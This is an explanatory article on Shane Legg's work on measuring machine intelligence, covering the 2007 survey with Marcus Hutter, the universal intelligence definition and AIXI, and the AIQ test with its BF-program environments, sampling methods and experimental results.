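# Shane Legg's work on testing machine intelligence: the 2007 survey and the AIQ test

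## The 2007 survey and the definition it favoured

A test of machine intelligence is a procedure for deciding how intelligent an artificial system is, or whether it is intelligent at all. Alan Turing proposed the best-known one, the Turing test, in 1950. In it, a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, worked on alternatives early in his career. In 2007 he and Marcus Hutter surveyed the existing tests and argued for their own mathematical definition of intelligence. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness turned that definition into a test that can be run on a computer, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

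At the time of the survey, Legg was finishing a doctorate at IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano, Switzerland. His supervisor, Hutter, held posts in Canberra and had spent years on the theory of an ideal learning machine. In his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) describes the overview of tests as his own work and the definition as his reformulation of an earlier idea by Hutter.

In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) thought that the field had neglected the question of how to define and test intelligence. Most researchers knew only of the Turing test, which Turing had devised to avoid defining intelligence. A researcher therefore learns almost nothing about what intelligence is from whether a machine passes. Other people had proposed definitions and tests, but the community had mostly ignored them, and as far as Legg and Hutter knew, nobody had collected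 them in one place.

### Agents, environments and simplicity

The survey's own proposal uses a few ideas from computer science. The system under test is called an agent, and the task it faces is called an environment. After each action the agent chooses, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), a longer paper from the same month, illustrates this with a coin game. The player guesses whether two tossed coins will show zero, one or two heads, and wins the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

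Testers use rewards here, as they do in animal experiments, because they cannot explain the goal to a dog or assume that a machine understands instructions. A low score may therefore mean that the agent failed to work out what the task was, rather than that it failed at the task.

Occam's razor is the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests implicitly rely on it. People asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, so 10 is the right answer only because the simpler rule is preferred.

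Kolmogorov complexity measures how simple an object is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because almost no such string has a program much shorter than itself. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the definition needs a reference machine, which is the universal computer or programming language used for the programs. Changing the reference machine changes the complexity of any object by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages.

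### The existing tests and the objections to them

The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle argued that passing the Turing test does not establish intelligence. A machine could in principle pass by looking up each reply in a vast table, though nobody could build such a table. Several researchers responded with stricter versions of the test, which Legg sets out in his thesis. The total Turing test requires the machine to handle every kind of input a human can, so it needs senses and a body. The truly total version tests a whole "race" of machines over a long period. In the inverted version, the machine is the judge and has to tell humans from machines. David Dowe proposed also requiring the machine to hold a compressed representation of its subject, which would exclude the lookup table.

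The look-up table objection applies to any test that considers only behaviour, including universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept this, but they do not mind how a machine succeeds if it does so across a huge range of problems.

The opposite complaint, that an intelligent machine could still fail, was more common by their account. To pass, a machine needs a detailed model of human habits, and has to make typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic. The verdict also depends on the judges. In one restricted contest, judges took a human for a machine, and one of them explained that "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

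Legg and Hutter also argued that the Turing test could not guide research because AI systems were then a long way from passing an unrestricted version. That judgement is now dated. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) ran two randomised, controlled experiments in which participants talked with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then judged which was human. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a human-like persona, and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time with the same instructions. They picked GPT-4o, which had no persona, 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s.

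A five-minute test with ordinary participants is easier to pass than a long interrogation by experts, so the experiments do not settle whether a machine could pass an unrestricted test. They do show that machines are no longer as far from passing as they were in 2007. They also support the complaint that the test measures humanness rather than intelligence, because the winning systems had instructions on how to seem human.

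Matt Mahoney had proposed replacing the Turing test's conversation with text compression. A program that knows a language well can store a text in fewer bits, much as a person who knows a subject can fill in missing words. The test gives a graded score instead of a pass or fail. The best compressors of the time needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, and humans needed about 1. In 2006 Hutter set up the Hutter Prize, which applies the idea to a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia.

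Compression is connected to intelligence through prediction. If a program assigns probability p to the character that comes next, an encoder can store that character in about −log₂ p bits. A character with probability one half takes one bit and a character with probability one eighth takes three, so better predictions produce shorter files. A program that compressed human dialogue extremely well would therefore predict accurately which replies are likely at any point in a conversation, and could use those predictions to pass the Turing test.

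The survey's objection was that nobody knew whether a powerful compressor would easily turn into a general-purpose AI. Developers of large language models have since run something close to that experiment. The first and largest stage of training rewards a model for assigning high probability to the next piece of text, which amounts to minimising the text's compressed length, leaving aside the size of the model itself. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Grégoire Delétang, Anian Ruoss and colleagues (2023), including Hutter and Veness, demonstrated the link by using Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text, to compress images and speech. It beat the standard formats, PNG for images and FLAC for speech.

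Models built this way now write software, prove theorems and hold conversations, so the doubt of 2007 has largely been resolved in favour of compression. However, developers also train the models on human preferences and on tasks with checkable answers before releasing them. Prediction supplied most of the knowledge, but a model trained only to predict continues a text and does not reliably pursue a goal. Interest in compression as a test has also continued. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, uses compressed modelling and prediction to evaluate frontier models.

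Two groups used child development as a guide. The HAL project, at the company Artificial Intelligence NV, scored a system's conversation with measures that linguists use for children, such as vocabulary size and length of utterance. IBM's Joshua Blue project aimed at a "toddler Turing test", in which a machine passes for a young child, though its designers had not fully specified the test. A third project, a2i2, aimed at the abilities of a small mammal but had not published its tests. Legg and Hutter thought that aiming at a small mammal's abilities had some use as a guide to early development, but they saw no evidence that it would scale to higher intelligence.

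The Turing Ratio, from Hassan Masum and colleagues, rates systems by comparing them in pairs over many tasks and games, as chess federations rate players. Masum's group admitted that they did not know which tasks to include or how to measure the breadth and importance of each. Legg and Hutter thought these questions were most of the problem and judged the method incomplete.

Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski suggested an approach called Psychometric AI, in which an agent is intelligent if it excels at all established intelligence tests for humans. Such tests rely on the test-taker being more than a collection of tricks for answering IQ questions, and a computer may not be. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes a program by Pritika Sanghi and Dowe that consisted of about 960 lines of Perl and a word list. Sanghi and Dowe had noticed that most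 IQ questions come in a few formats, such as inserting a missing letter or number, and wrote code for those formats. The program scored above the human average of 100 on some tests, but it could do nothing besides answer such questions.

The remaining two proposals are mathematical. In Warren Smith's test, an algorithm generates problems, and the agent may revise its answers as often as it likes. Its last score on each problem is added to a running total. Smith admitted only problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. Legg and Hutter saw no reason to include that limit in a definition of intelligence, since an agent that could also solve harder problems would surely be more intelligent. Smith also left it to researchers to fill a common pool of problems later.

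José Hernández-Orallo's C-test came closest to what Legg and Hutter wanted. It consists of letter sequences like those in IQ tests, except that the difficulty of each one is calculated. The sequence a, d, g, j, with answer m, has complexity 9, and c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, with answer d, has complexity 14. The test uses Levin's Kt complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A computer can work out Kt complexity, whereas no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Each sequence has one explanation much simpler than its rivals, so there is no dispute over the answer. Legg reports that people's scores on the test correlated positively with their IQ scores.

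Legg and Hutter objected that the C-test is passive. The person or program taking it predicts a sequence, and the prediction has no effect on what comes next. In most real situations actions change the future, and they wrote that success requires more than being "an insightful spectator". An excellent sequence predictor might be unable to do a task that needs planning.

### The formula for universal intelligence

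Universal intelligence keeps the mathematical basis of the C-test and replaces the sequences with interactive environments. It was older than the survey: Fievet (2005), in *Measuring the intelligence of a machine*, had already presented the method to readers of a French magazine. Informally, intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

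The letter π stands for the agent, and μ for one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, including those with random behaviour as long as a program can calculate the probabilities. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ over an unlimited run. Legg and Hutter require that no environment give more than 1 in total reward, which keeps V finite and saves them from choosing how to weight late rewards against early ones. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment. The sum runs over every environment in E, and Υ is the agent's score.

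The factor 2 to the power −K(μ) is the weight of each environment. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and the total would be either zero or infinite. Following Occam's razor, the definition gives simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. An agent that favours simple explanations will do well on average under this weighting, and Legg and Hutter regard this preference as part of intelligence.

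Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. An environment with an elaborate structure is still trivially easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The weights depend on the complexity of the environment as a whole, because an agent has to guess at the whole environment when it chooses between explanations.

Legg and Hutter applied the definition to some simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it excels in one environment of small weight and fails in nearly all others. A very basic learner scores higher than both. It keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation, and usually takes the action with the highest average, but one time in ten it acts at random. With a memory of two steps, it can also exploit an environment that rewards alternating between "up" and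 "down".

An agent that plans ahead scores higher still. Imagine an agent at the foot of a playground slide, where resting gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives sixteen times the reward for resting. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from an occasional random climb, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs. The ranking matches intuition in each of these cases, but Legg and Hutter reached it by reasoning about the formula, without running experiments. They concede that for more elaborate agents it is usually hard to prove which of two scores higher, and they did not know where a human would rank.

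AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, is at the top of the scale. It begins by giving every computable environment μ the weight 2 to the power −K(μ). As observations arrive, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted them. Before each action, it considers all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No agent can score higher, because Υ is an average of expected reward under those same starting weights.

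AIXI therefore comes first by design. Legg and Hutter derived the formula from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations, so the result does not independently support the definition. Hutter's convergence proofs provide stronger support because they show that AIXI's performance approaches the optimum in any environment where a general agent can achieve this.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment μ, and confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those programs never stop, and no general method can identify all the ones that don't. A search can find shorter and shorter programs but cannot always establish that it has found the shortest. The sum also has infinitely many terms, and each term assumes an endless run. AIXI is uncomputable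 because it also depends on K, and it would be far too slow to use even if K were available.

### How the authors rated the proposals

The survey closes with a table that rates eleven proposals on twelve properties. A valid test measures intelligence rather than a related quantity, and an informative one returns a number or a set of numbers. A test has wide range if its scale extends from very low intelligence to superhuman levels, and it is general if it could apply to anything from a fly to a learning algorithm. A dynamic test measures learning over time. An unbiased test favours no culture or species, and a universal one is not centred on humans. A fundamental test will not need revision as technology changes. The remaining properties are formal, objective, fully defined and practical, where practical means quick and automatic. A final column shows whether each proposal is a test, a definition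 or something in between.

The ratings below come from *Universal Intelligence*, which prints the comparison with the same rows and columns. Y means yes, D debatable, N no, and ? unknown, usually because the proposal was too vague to rate.

| Proposal | Valid | Informative | Wide range | General | Dynamic | Unbiased | Fundamental | Formal | Objective | Fully defined | Universal | Practical | Kind |
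|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | D | N | N | N | D | N | N | N | N | D | N | D | test |
| Total Turing test | D | N | N | N | D | N | N | N | N | D | N | N | test |
| Inverted Turing test | D | D | N | N | D | N | N | N | N | D | N | D | test |
| Toddler Turing test | D | N | N | N | D | N | N | N | N | N | N | D | test |
| Linguistic complexity | D | Y | D | N | N | N | N | D | D | N | D | D | test |
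| Text compression | D | Y | Y | D | N | D | D | Y | Y | Y | D | Y | test |
| Turing Ratio | D | Y | Y | Y | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | N | ? | ? | between |
| Psychometric AI | Y | Y | D | Y | ? | D | N | D | D | D | N | D | between |
| Smith's test | D | Y | Y | D | N | ? | Y | Y | Y | N | ? | D | between |
| C-test | D | Y | Y | D | N | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | between |
| Universal intelligence | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | N | definition |

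Universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's own proposal, scores highest, with a yes on eleven of the twelve properties. The C-test gets nine and the Turing test none. Legg and Hutter chose the properties and did the ratings themselves. They say that they tried to be fair and that some of the ratings are debatable.

In the survey's comparison table, Legg and Hutter's own definition gets a "yes" for "valid" based on an argument from what psychologists mean by intelligence, while the C-test, whose scores correlate with IQ in people, gets only "debatable". The definition also gets a "yes" for "unbiased", although Legg and Hutter admit in the same paper that changing the reference machine can alter which of two agents ranks higher. The table has no columns for repeatability or the power to predict later performance, though their discussion of human tests names both as marks of a good test. The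 definition could not have scored well on either, because nobody had applied it to a machine.

The definition's one "no" is for practicality, which is a serious failing in a survey of tests. Legg and Hutter defend the definition by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity. No one can check that in full, so statisticians test for as many regularities as they can. If a random sequence were defined as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter think intelligence should likewise be defined first, and that researchers should then look for better approximations to the definition.

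Legg and Hutter also outlined how to approximate the measure. A tester would generate a large sample of random programs, treat each as an environment, run the agent in all of them and combine the rewards, giving more weight to the simpler programs. Because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, they suggested replacing it with Levin's Kt complexity, as in the C-test, or Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, which also takes running time into account. They wrote that the work would be "a significant project in its own right", and Legg returned to it with Veness four years later.

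## How the AIQ test produces a score

Legg presented an early version of the test in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to Bayesian Investor's *quantifying artificial intelligence* (2010), a blog post about the talk, the test could score a program automatically on more than 1,000 environments, and Legg said that much of the work had happened in the previous week. He did not specify the set of environments, saying that doing so would take a 50-page paper. He trusted the set because different subsets gave roughly similar results, and because a person who tried a few environments found some easy, some very challenging and some too hard to understand. The blogger wanted a fuller description to judge whether the environments favoured MC-AIXI, the runnable approximation of AIXI that Legg was testing.

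Legg and Veness (2011) gave that description in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Legg was by then at DeepMind, and Veness, who had developed MC-AIXI with colleagues, was at the University of Alberta. The paper appeared in 2013 in *Algorithmic Probability and Friends*, a collection edited by Dowe. Legg and Veness also released the source code, and researchers still use the test. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, ran a Python 3 version of it on agents that learn with neural networks.

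### Drawing environments at random

Universal intelligence weights each environment by its Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. Legg and Veness avoided the computation by drawing environments at random in a way that favours simple ones. Imagine a generator that writes a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit and stops when the program is complete. It produces any particular 10-bit program with a probability of one in 1,024, and any particular 20-bit program with a probability of about one in a million. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of entering the sample, just as each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the definition. Multiplying the results by a weight as well would count simplicity twice, so the tester takes a plain average:

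$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{\hat{V}_1 + \hat{V}_2 + \dots + \hat{V}_N}{N}$$

Here π is the agent and N is the number of programs in the sample. V̂₁ is the reward the agent collects in a single episode with the first program as its environment, V̂₂ is the reward with the second, and so on. The hats mark estimates.

Legg and Veness describe each V̂ as the total reward from the episode, but the reported scores must be averages per cycle. Rewards in the test range from −100 to +100, so a total over 100,000 cycles could reach ten million. But Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, reported mean scores of about 27 to 52 for groups of MC-AIXI settings with episodes of that length.

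Several programs can produce the same environment, and each one makes that environment more likely to be sampled. Suppose the shortest program for an environment has 10 bits, and four other programs with 12 bits each produce the same environment. The four together are as likely to be sampled as the shortest one, so the environment has twice the weight that its shortest program alone would give it. Ray Solomonoff used this kind of weighting in his theory of prediction in the 1960s. The shortest program still contributes more than any other single program, so simple environments remain the most likely.

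Random sampling also removes the need for Levin's Kt complexity, the substitute that Legg and Hutter suggested in 2007, and saves a great deal of computation. According to Legg and Veness, the C-test required running more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of a 15-symbol program. AIQ only has to run the programs in its sample.

### The extended BF machine

The generator needs a language that makes it easy to produce valid programs and tell where each one ends. Legg and Veness chose BF, which Urban Müller released in 1993. A BF program works on a row of memory cells called the work tape, with a pointer marking the current cell. It reads input from a second tape and writes output to a third. The test extends BF's eight instructions with one for randomness and a marker for the end of the program.

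| Symbol | Effect |
|---|---|
| `>` | move the pointer one cell to the right |
| `<` | move the pointer one cell to the left |
| `+` | add 1 to the current cell |
| `-` | subtract 1 from the current cell |
| `.` | write the current cell to the output tape |
| `,` | read a symbol from the input tape into the current cell |
| `[` | start a loop if the current cell is not zero |
| `]` | return to the start of the loop |
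| `%` | put a random symbol in the current cell (added for AIQ) |
| `#` | end of the program (marker) |

Each cell holds a whole number from a small range that wraps around. The default setting has five symbols, which can be numbered 0 to 4, so adding 1 to a cell that holds 4 gives 0. The agent has five possible actions, and each observation is one of five symbols. Legg and Veness added the `%` instruction to make some environments unpredictable, since an ordinary BF program always gives the same output for the same input.

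In each cycle, the test puts the agent's action and a history of its earlier actions on the input tape, then runs the program. The first symbol the program writes is the reward, which the test converts to a number between −100 and +100. The next symbol is the observation. The history makes it easier for a program to base rewards on the agent's earlier actions. It also keeps a program that reads several input symbols from running out of input.

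Many random programs are useless as environments, so the test cleans up and filters them first. It deletes code that has no effect, such as `+-`, `><` and `[]`, which makes the programs shorter and faster. Deleting `[]` also removes the most common kind of pointless infinite loop. The test then rejects any program that lacks a read or a write instruction. Without a read instruction, the agent's actions could not affect anything, and without a write instruction, the agent would receive no output.

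Some of the remaining programs never stop, which for a practical test is no worse than taking far too long. Legg and Veness therefore set a limit of 1,000 computation steps per cycle and discarded any program that ever exceeded it. They also made the machine end the cycle as soon as a program tries to write more symbols than the reward and observation require, which halts many loops. With this rule, about 90% of programs stay within the limit.

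The programs that survive are often hard to read. Vadinský gives this one as an example:

`+[[[+>]<<.,<%->]%,>-<],+[+>.,.%]+>.%%....<+#`

Legg and Veness looked through a variety of the environments and found that those with programs of fewer than five symbols were not very interesting, while many of those with about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible.

Each program also begins with a sign bit, which the generator sets at random. If the bit is on, the test reverses the sign of every reward, so +100 becomes −100. As a result, an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero, a baseline that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggested in 2010.

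### A worked example

A simple, invented example is the program `,..` on a five-symbol tape. In this example, the agent's latest action comes first on the input tape, and the five symbols correspond to rewards of −100, −50, 0, +50 and +100.

The comma copies the agent's action into the current cell. The first full stop writes that symbol as the reward, and the second writes it again as the observation. The reward therefore depends on the action chosen. An agent that always chooses symbol 4 earns +100 in every cycle. With the sign bit on, the same agent earns −100 in every cycle, so its average over the two versions is zero.

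Any agent that ignores its rewards also scores zero, however elaborate its behaviour. The sign bit changes only the rewards, so such an agent behaves the same way in both versions, and its gains in one cancel its losses in the other. To score above zero, an agent has to use the rewards to find out which actions earn reward.

A simple learner could try all the actions, find the one with the highest reward, and then choose it 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cycles it would act at random, with an average reward of zero because the five rewards sum to zero. Its overall average reward would approach 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. With the sign bit on, symbol 0 becomes the best action, and the learner's average again approaches +90.

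An episode includes the time the learner spends learning. If the learner spends its first 100 cycles choosing at random, it averages 81 over an episode of 1,000 cycles and 89.9 over one of 100,000. AIQ scores therefore depend on episode length and are comparable only when that length is the same.

Suppose the sample contains one other program, `[-].,.`. The loop `[-]` counts the current cell down to zero, so the program always writes zero as the reward, whatever the agent does. Every agent gets −100 per cycle in one version and +100 in the other, an average of zero. If the test ran both programs with both signs in long episodes, the learner's AIQ would be about (90 + 0) / 2 = 45. A real test averages results from thousands of programs in the same way.

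The second program also shows why no agent can reach 100. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike makes the equivalent point about the original definition. Rewards in that definition lie between 0 and 1, and the possible environments include a "heaven" that always gives 1 and a "hell" that always gives 0, so no agent can get the top reward everywhere. Leike cites Legg and Veness for the idea of choosing symmetric weights that put the random agent at the midpoint, which is ½ on that scale and zero in AIQ. Nobody has calculated the highest score an agent could achieve on AIQ, and Vadinský lists the gap between the theoretical and the achievable maximum among the open questions about interpreting scores.

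### Reducing the sampling noise

An AIQ score is an estimate that varies with the programs sampled. The standard error, which measures this variation, shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many programs. For an advanced agent, even one episode can take a lot of computing. Legg and Veness ran episodes in parallel on several processor cores, which they said could easily make the test ten times faster. They also used statistical methods that make the estimate more precise for the same number of episodes.

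The most effective of these was stratified sampling, which improved performance roughly fourfold. The test sorts programs into groups, or strata, by simple properties such as their length and whether they contain particular patterns of symbols. It estimates the agent's average reward in each stratum, then combines these averages, weighting each by the probability that a random program falls in that stratum. The test can therefore sample some strata more heavily than others without biasing the score.

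The best allocation gives each stratum episodes in proportion to its probability times the standard deviation of the agent's rewards in it. Suppose 80% of programs are in a stratum where the standard deviation is 10, and the other 20% are in one where it is 60. The products are 8 and 12, so the second stratum should get 60% of the episodes. Nobody knows the standard deviations in advance, so the test estimates them as it runs and adjusts the allocation. Legg and Veness took the procedure from Pierre Étoré and Benjamin Jourdain, who had also worked out how to calculate confidence intervals for the result.

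The procedure shifted sampling away from the simplest programs. Programs of up to 10 symbols made up almost 40% of the environments the generator produced, but only 20% of those the procedure selected when Legg and Veness tested HLQ(λ), a learning agent that adjusts its own learning rate. The procedure concentrated on programs of 20 to 40 symbols. The short programs kept their full weight in the score because the test combines the strata according to their original probabilities.

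Another method, common random numbers, helps when a researcher wants to compare two agents, such as an old and a new version of the same program. If each agent faced its own random sample, one might score higher only because it drew easier environments. The test therefore runs both agents on the same programs and estimates the difference between them. The variance of that difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi') - \hat{\Upsilon}(\pi)] = \mathrm{Var}[\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi')] + \mathrm{Var}[\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi)] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi'), \hat{\Upsilon}(\pi)]$$

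The last term is the covariance, which is positive when the two agents tend to do well on the same samples. For example, if each score has a variance of 4 and the covariance is 3, the variance of the difference falls from 8 to 2. Legg and Veness did not report how much the method reduced variance in their own tests. The reduction should be largest for similar agents, because they tend to succeed and fail in the same environments.

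Legg and Veness also ran every program twice, once with the sign bit off and once with it on, and averaged the results. This technique, called antithetic variates, works well when a high result in one run tends to go with a low result in the other, so that the errors cancel. For the random agent, the two results were strongly opposed and the gain was very large. For the other agents, the gain was usually less than a factor of 1.5. The worked example suggests a reason, since an agent that ignores rewards gets +100 and −100 from the program `,..`, while a learner gets about +90 both times, which leaves little to cancel. The method still removes noise from environments such as `[-].,.`, where the agent has no influence on its reward.

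### How AIQ differs from the definition

The biggest change is in how AIQ treats simplicity. The definition weights an environment by the length of its shortest program, while AIQ samples programs without determining whether a shorter one would produce the same environment. Legg and Veness acknowledge this as a disadvantage. A researcher who wants to know how an agent copes with increasing complexity can sort the results by program length, but a long program may produce a simple environment. Deleting redundant pairs like `+-` removes only the most obvious cases. The average score is unaffected, because the sampling gives environments appropriate weights even when their complexity is unknown.

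The time limit restricts the test to environments that can produce each response within 1,000 steps, a restriction the definition does not have. Legg and Veness expected faster hardware to allow higher limits and so more accurate estimates.

AIQ also replaces an unlimited future with episodes of fixed length. The definition's cap of 1 on total reward is impractical because a tester can't tell whether a random program will stay within it. Legg and Veness considered geometric discounting, in which each cycle's reward counts for slightly less than the one before. The total then stays finite, and the test can stop once the remaining rewards are too small to matter. However, discounting gives the least weight to the later cycles, when the agent has learned the most. If each reward counted for 99% of the previous one, a reward 1,000 cycles into the episode would have less than a twenty-thousandth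 of the first one's weight. Legg and Veness chose instead to count all cycles equally and stop after a fixed number, so an agent gets no credit for anything it would have learned later.

The definition uses the agent's expected reward in each environment, which is the average over all possible random outcomes. AIQ instead uses the result of one episode. Because both the agent and the `%` instruction can behave randomly, that result can be above or below the expected reward, but it is right on average. Using one episode therefore adds noise to the score but not bias, and the noise largely averages out over thousands of programs.

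AIQ follows the definition in weighting environments by their simplicity, not by how hard they are for an agent. In the Czech master's thesis *Analýza obtížnosti prostředí v testu algoritmického IQ* (2026), Štipl examined the effect of this choice by searching for solutions to 5,715 environments and rating each environment's difficulty by the Levin complexity of its solution. Environments easier than the median accounted for 70% of the AIQ score, although they made up no more than half of the sample. The difficulty ratings correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the performance of 14 agents, so they capture only part of what makes an environment hard for existing agents.

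## What the AIQ experiments found

Legg and Veness tried the test on six agents they thought they could rank in advance. If the scores had come out in a very different order, the test or the definition behind it would probably have been flawed. Researchers in Prague later repeated the experiments and added agents that learn with neural networks.

### The six agents

Random chooses every action at random. Freq records the average reward after each action and usually takes the action with the highest average, but in a fixed fraction of cycles it acts at random. Because Freq ignores observations, it can handle a program like `,..`, where one action is always best, but not a program where the best action depends on the last observation.

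Q(0) is the basic form of Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. It keeps a table with an estimate Q(o, a) of how much reward will follow if it takes action a after observation o, including rewards in later cycles. After each cycle it corrects the estimate it has just used:

$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow Q(o,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a') - Q(o,a)\,\bigr]$$

Here r is the reward, o′ is the next observation, α is the learning rate, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. Suppose the old estimate is 40, the reward is 50 and the best estimate for the next observation is 60. If γ is 0.5 and α is 0.1, the term in brackets is 50 + 30 − 40 = 40, and the new estimate is 44.

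Q(λ) also corrects the estimates for earlier cycles, which helps when a reward depends on an action the agent took several steps earlier. HLQ(λ), by Hutter and Legg, is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.

MC-AIXI is the most complex of the six. AIXI weighs every computable environment and searches every possible future. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) replaced both steps with methods that a computer can run. To plan, MC-AIXI simulates a sample of possible futures and concentrates on the actions that look promising. This takes far less computation than a full search. With five actions, five observations and five rewards, each cycle can go 125 ways, so a full search only three cycles ahead would cover almost two million sequences.

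To simulate the future, MC-AIXI models its environment with context tree weighting, a method that combines the predictions of many simple models. Each model predicts what comes next from a limited stretch of recent history, and models that are simpler or have predicted well get more weight.

### The 2011 results

Legg and Veness used the five-symbol tape and several episode lengths, up to 100,000 cycles. They sampled 10,000 programs for each test, but fewer for MC-AIXI because it needs much more computation. They tried a range of settings for each learning agent and reported the best.

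In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the agents finished in the expected order. From lowest to highest, they were Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI. The sign bit ensures that Random scores zero. In shorter episodes, the learning agents all scored lower because they had less time to learn. MC-AIXI fell behind simpler agents, while the order of the others stayed the same. Legg and Veness concluded that MC-AIXI's model was the most powerful but slow to learn. They tried and failed to modify the agent to do well in short episodes too. They were unsure whether 100,000 cycles were enough for the more complicated agents to reach their highest scores.

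A second experiment compared weaker and stronger versions of MC-AIXI in episodes of 50,000 cycles. Increasing the number of simulated futures per action consistently raised the score. Increasing the context depth, which controls how much recent history the model can use, also raised the score at first. The scores seemed to level off at a depth of 8, although the error bars were too wide to be sure. Legg and Veness suggested that a deeper context might help only in longer episodes, since a larger model takes longer to learn.

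They then varied the test itself, using tapes with 2, 10 and 20 symbols, giving the agents longer observations, swapping the order of reward and observation, raising the limit on computation and trying discounting. None of these changes altered the overall pattern, though agents learned more slowly when there were more actions and observations.

Legg and Veness also generated 200,000 valid programs to see what kinds of programs the test was sampling. The number of programs fell exponentially with length, but a significant share had 20 symbols or more, so the scores do not depend only on very short programs.

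### Vadinský's replication

The 2011 paper describes its experiments only briefly. Ondřej Vadinský, at the University of Economics in Prague, wanted to improve the test and needed detailed results to compare against. In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), Vadinský repeated the experiments with the default settings, then varied the number of actions and the size of the observations. Freq and the three Q-learning agents performed much as they had in 2011, but MC-AIXI performed differently.

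The table gives score differences that Vadinský had reported in a 2016 talk. Each number, given with a confidence interval, is his best score for an agent minus Legg and Veness's best score for the same agent and episode length.

| Cycles per episode | Freq | Q(0) | Q(λ) | HLQ(λ) | MC-AIXI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.1 ± 0.6 | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.5 ± 0.6 | 3.5 ± 1.8 |
| 3,000 | 0.2 ± 0.6 | −0.2 ± 0.6 | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.7 | 2.5 ± 1.6 |
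| 10,000 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −0.1 ± 1.9 |
| 30,000 | −0.4 ± 0.7 | −1.1 ± 0.7 | −1.4 ± 0.7 | −1.4 ± 0.7 | −1.6 ± 1.7 |
| 100,000 | −1.0 ± 0.7 | −1.1 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 | −1.1 ± 0.7 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

At 100,000 cycles the four simpler agents all scored about one point lower than in 2011. Vadinský had drawn a new sample of programs, which may have been slightly harder for all four. MC-AIXI did better than in 2011 in short episodes and worse in long ones. Vadinský did not know which settings Legg and Veness had used for it, so he could not tell whether he was testing the same version. The agents still ranked in the same order by highest score as in 2011.

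To find good settings for MC-AIXI, Vadinský tried 840 combinations. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, those that planned only one cycle ahead averaged 39.8, and those that planned two to five ahead averaged 49.5. This fits Legg and Hutter's example of the playground slide.

Agents with the best group of settings averaged 51.9. They planned at least two cycles ahead, explored less as the episode went on, and had a context depth of 8. Otherwise similar agents with a depth of 16 or 32 averaged 50.0. Legg and Veness had wondered whether greater depth would help in episodes longer than 50,000 cycles, but it still did not help at 100,000. The worst group averaged 26.8.

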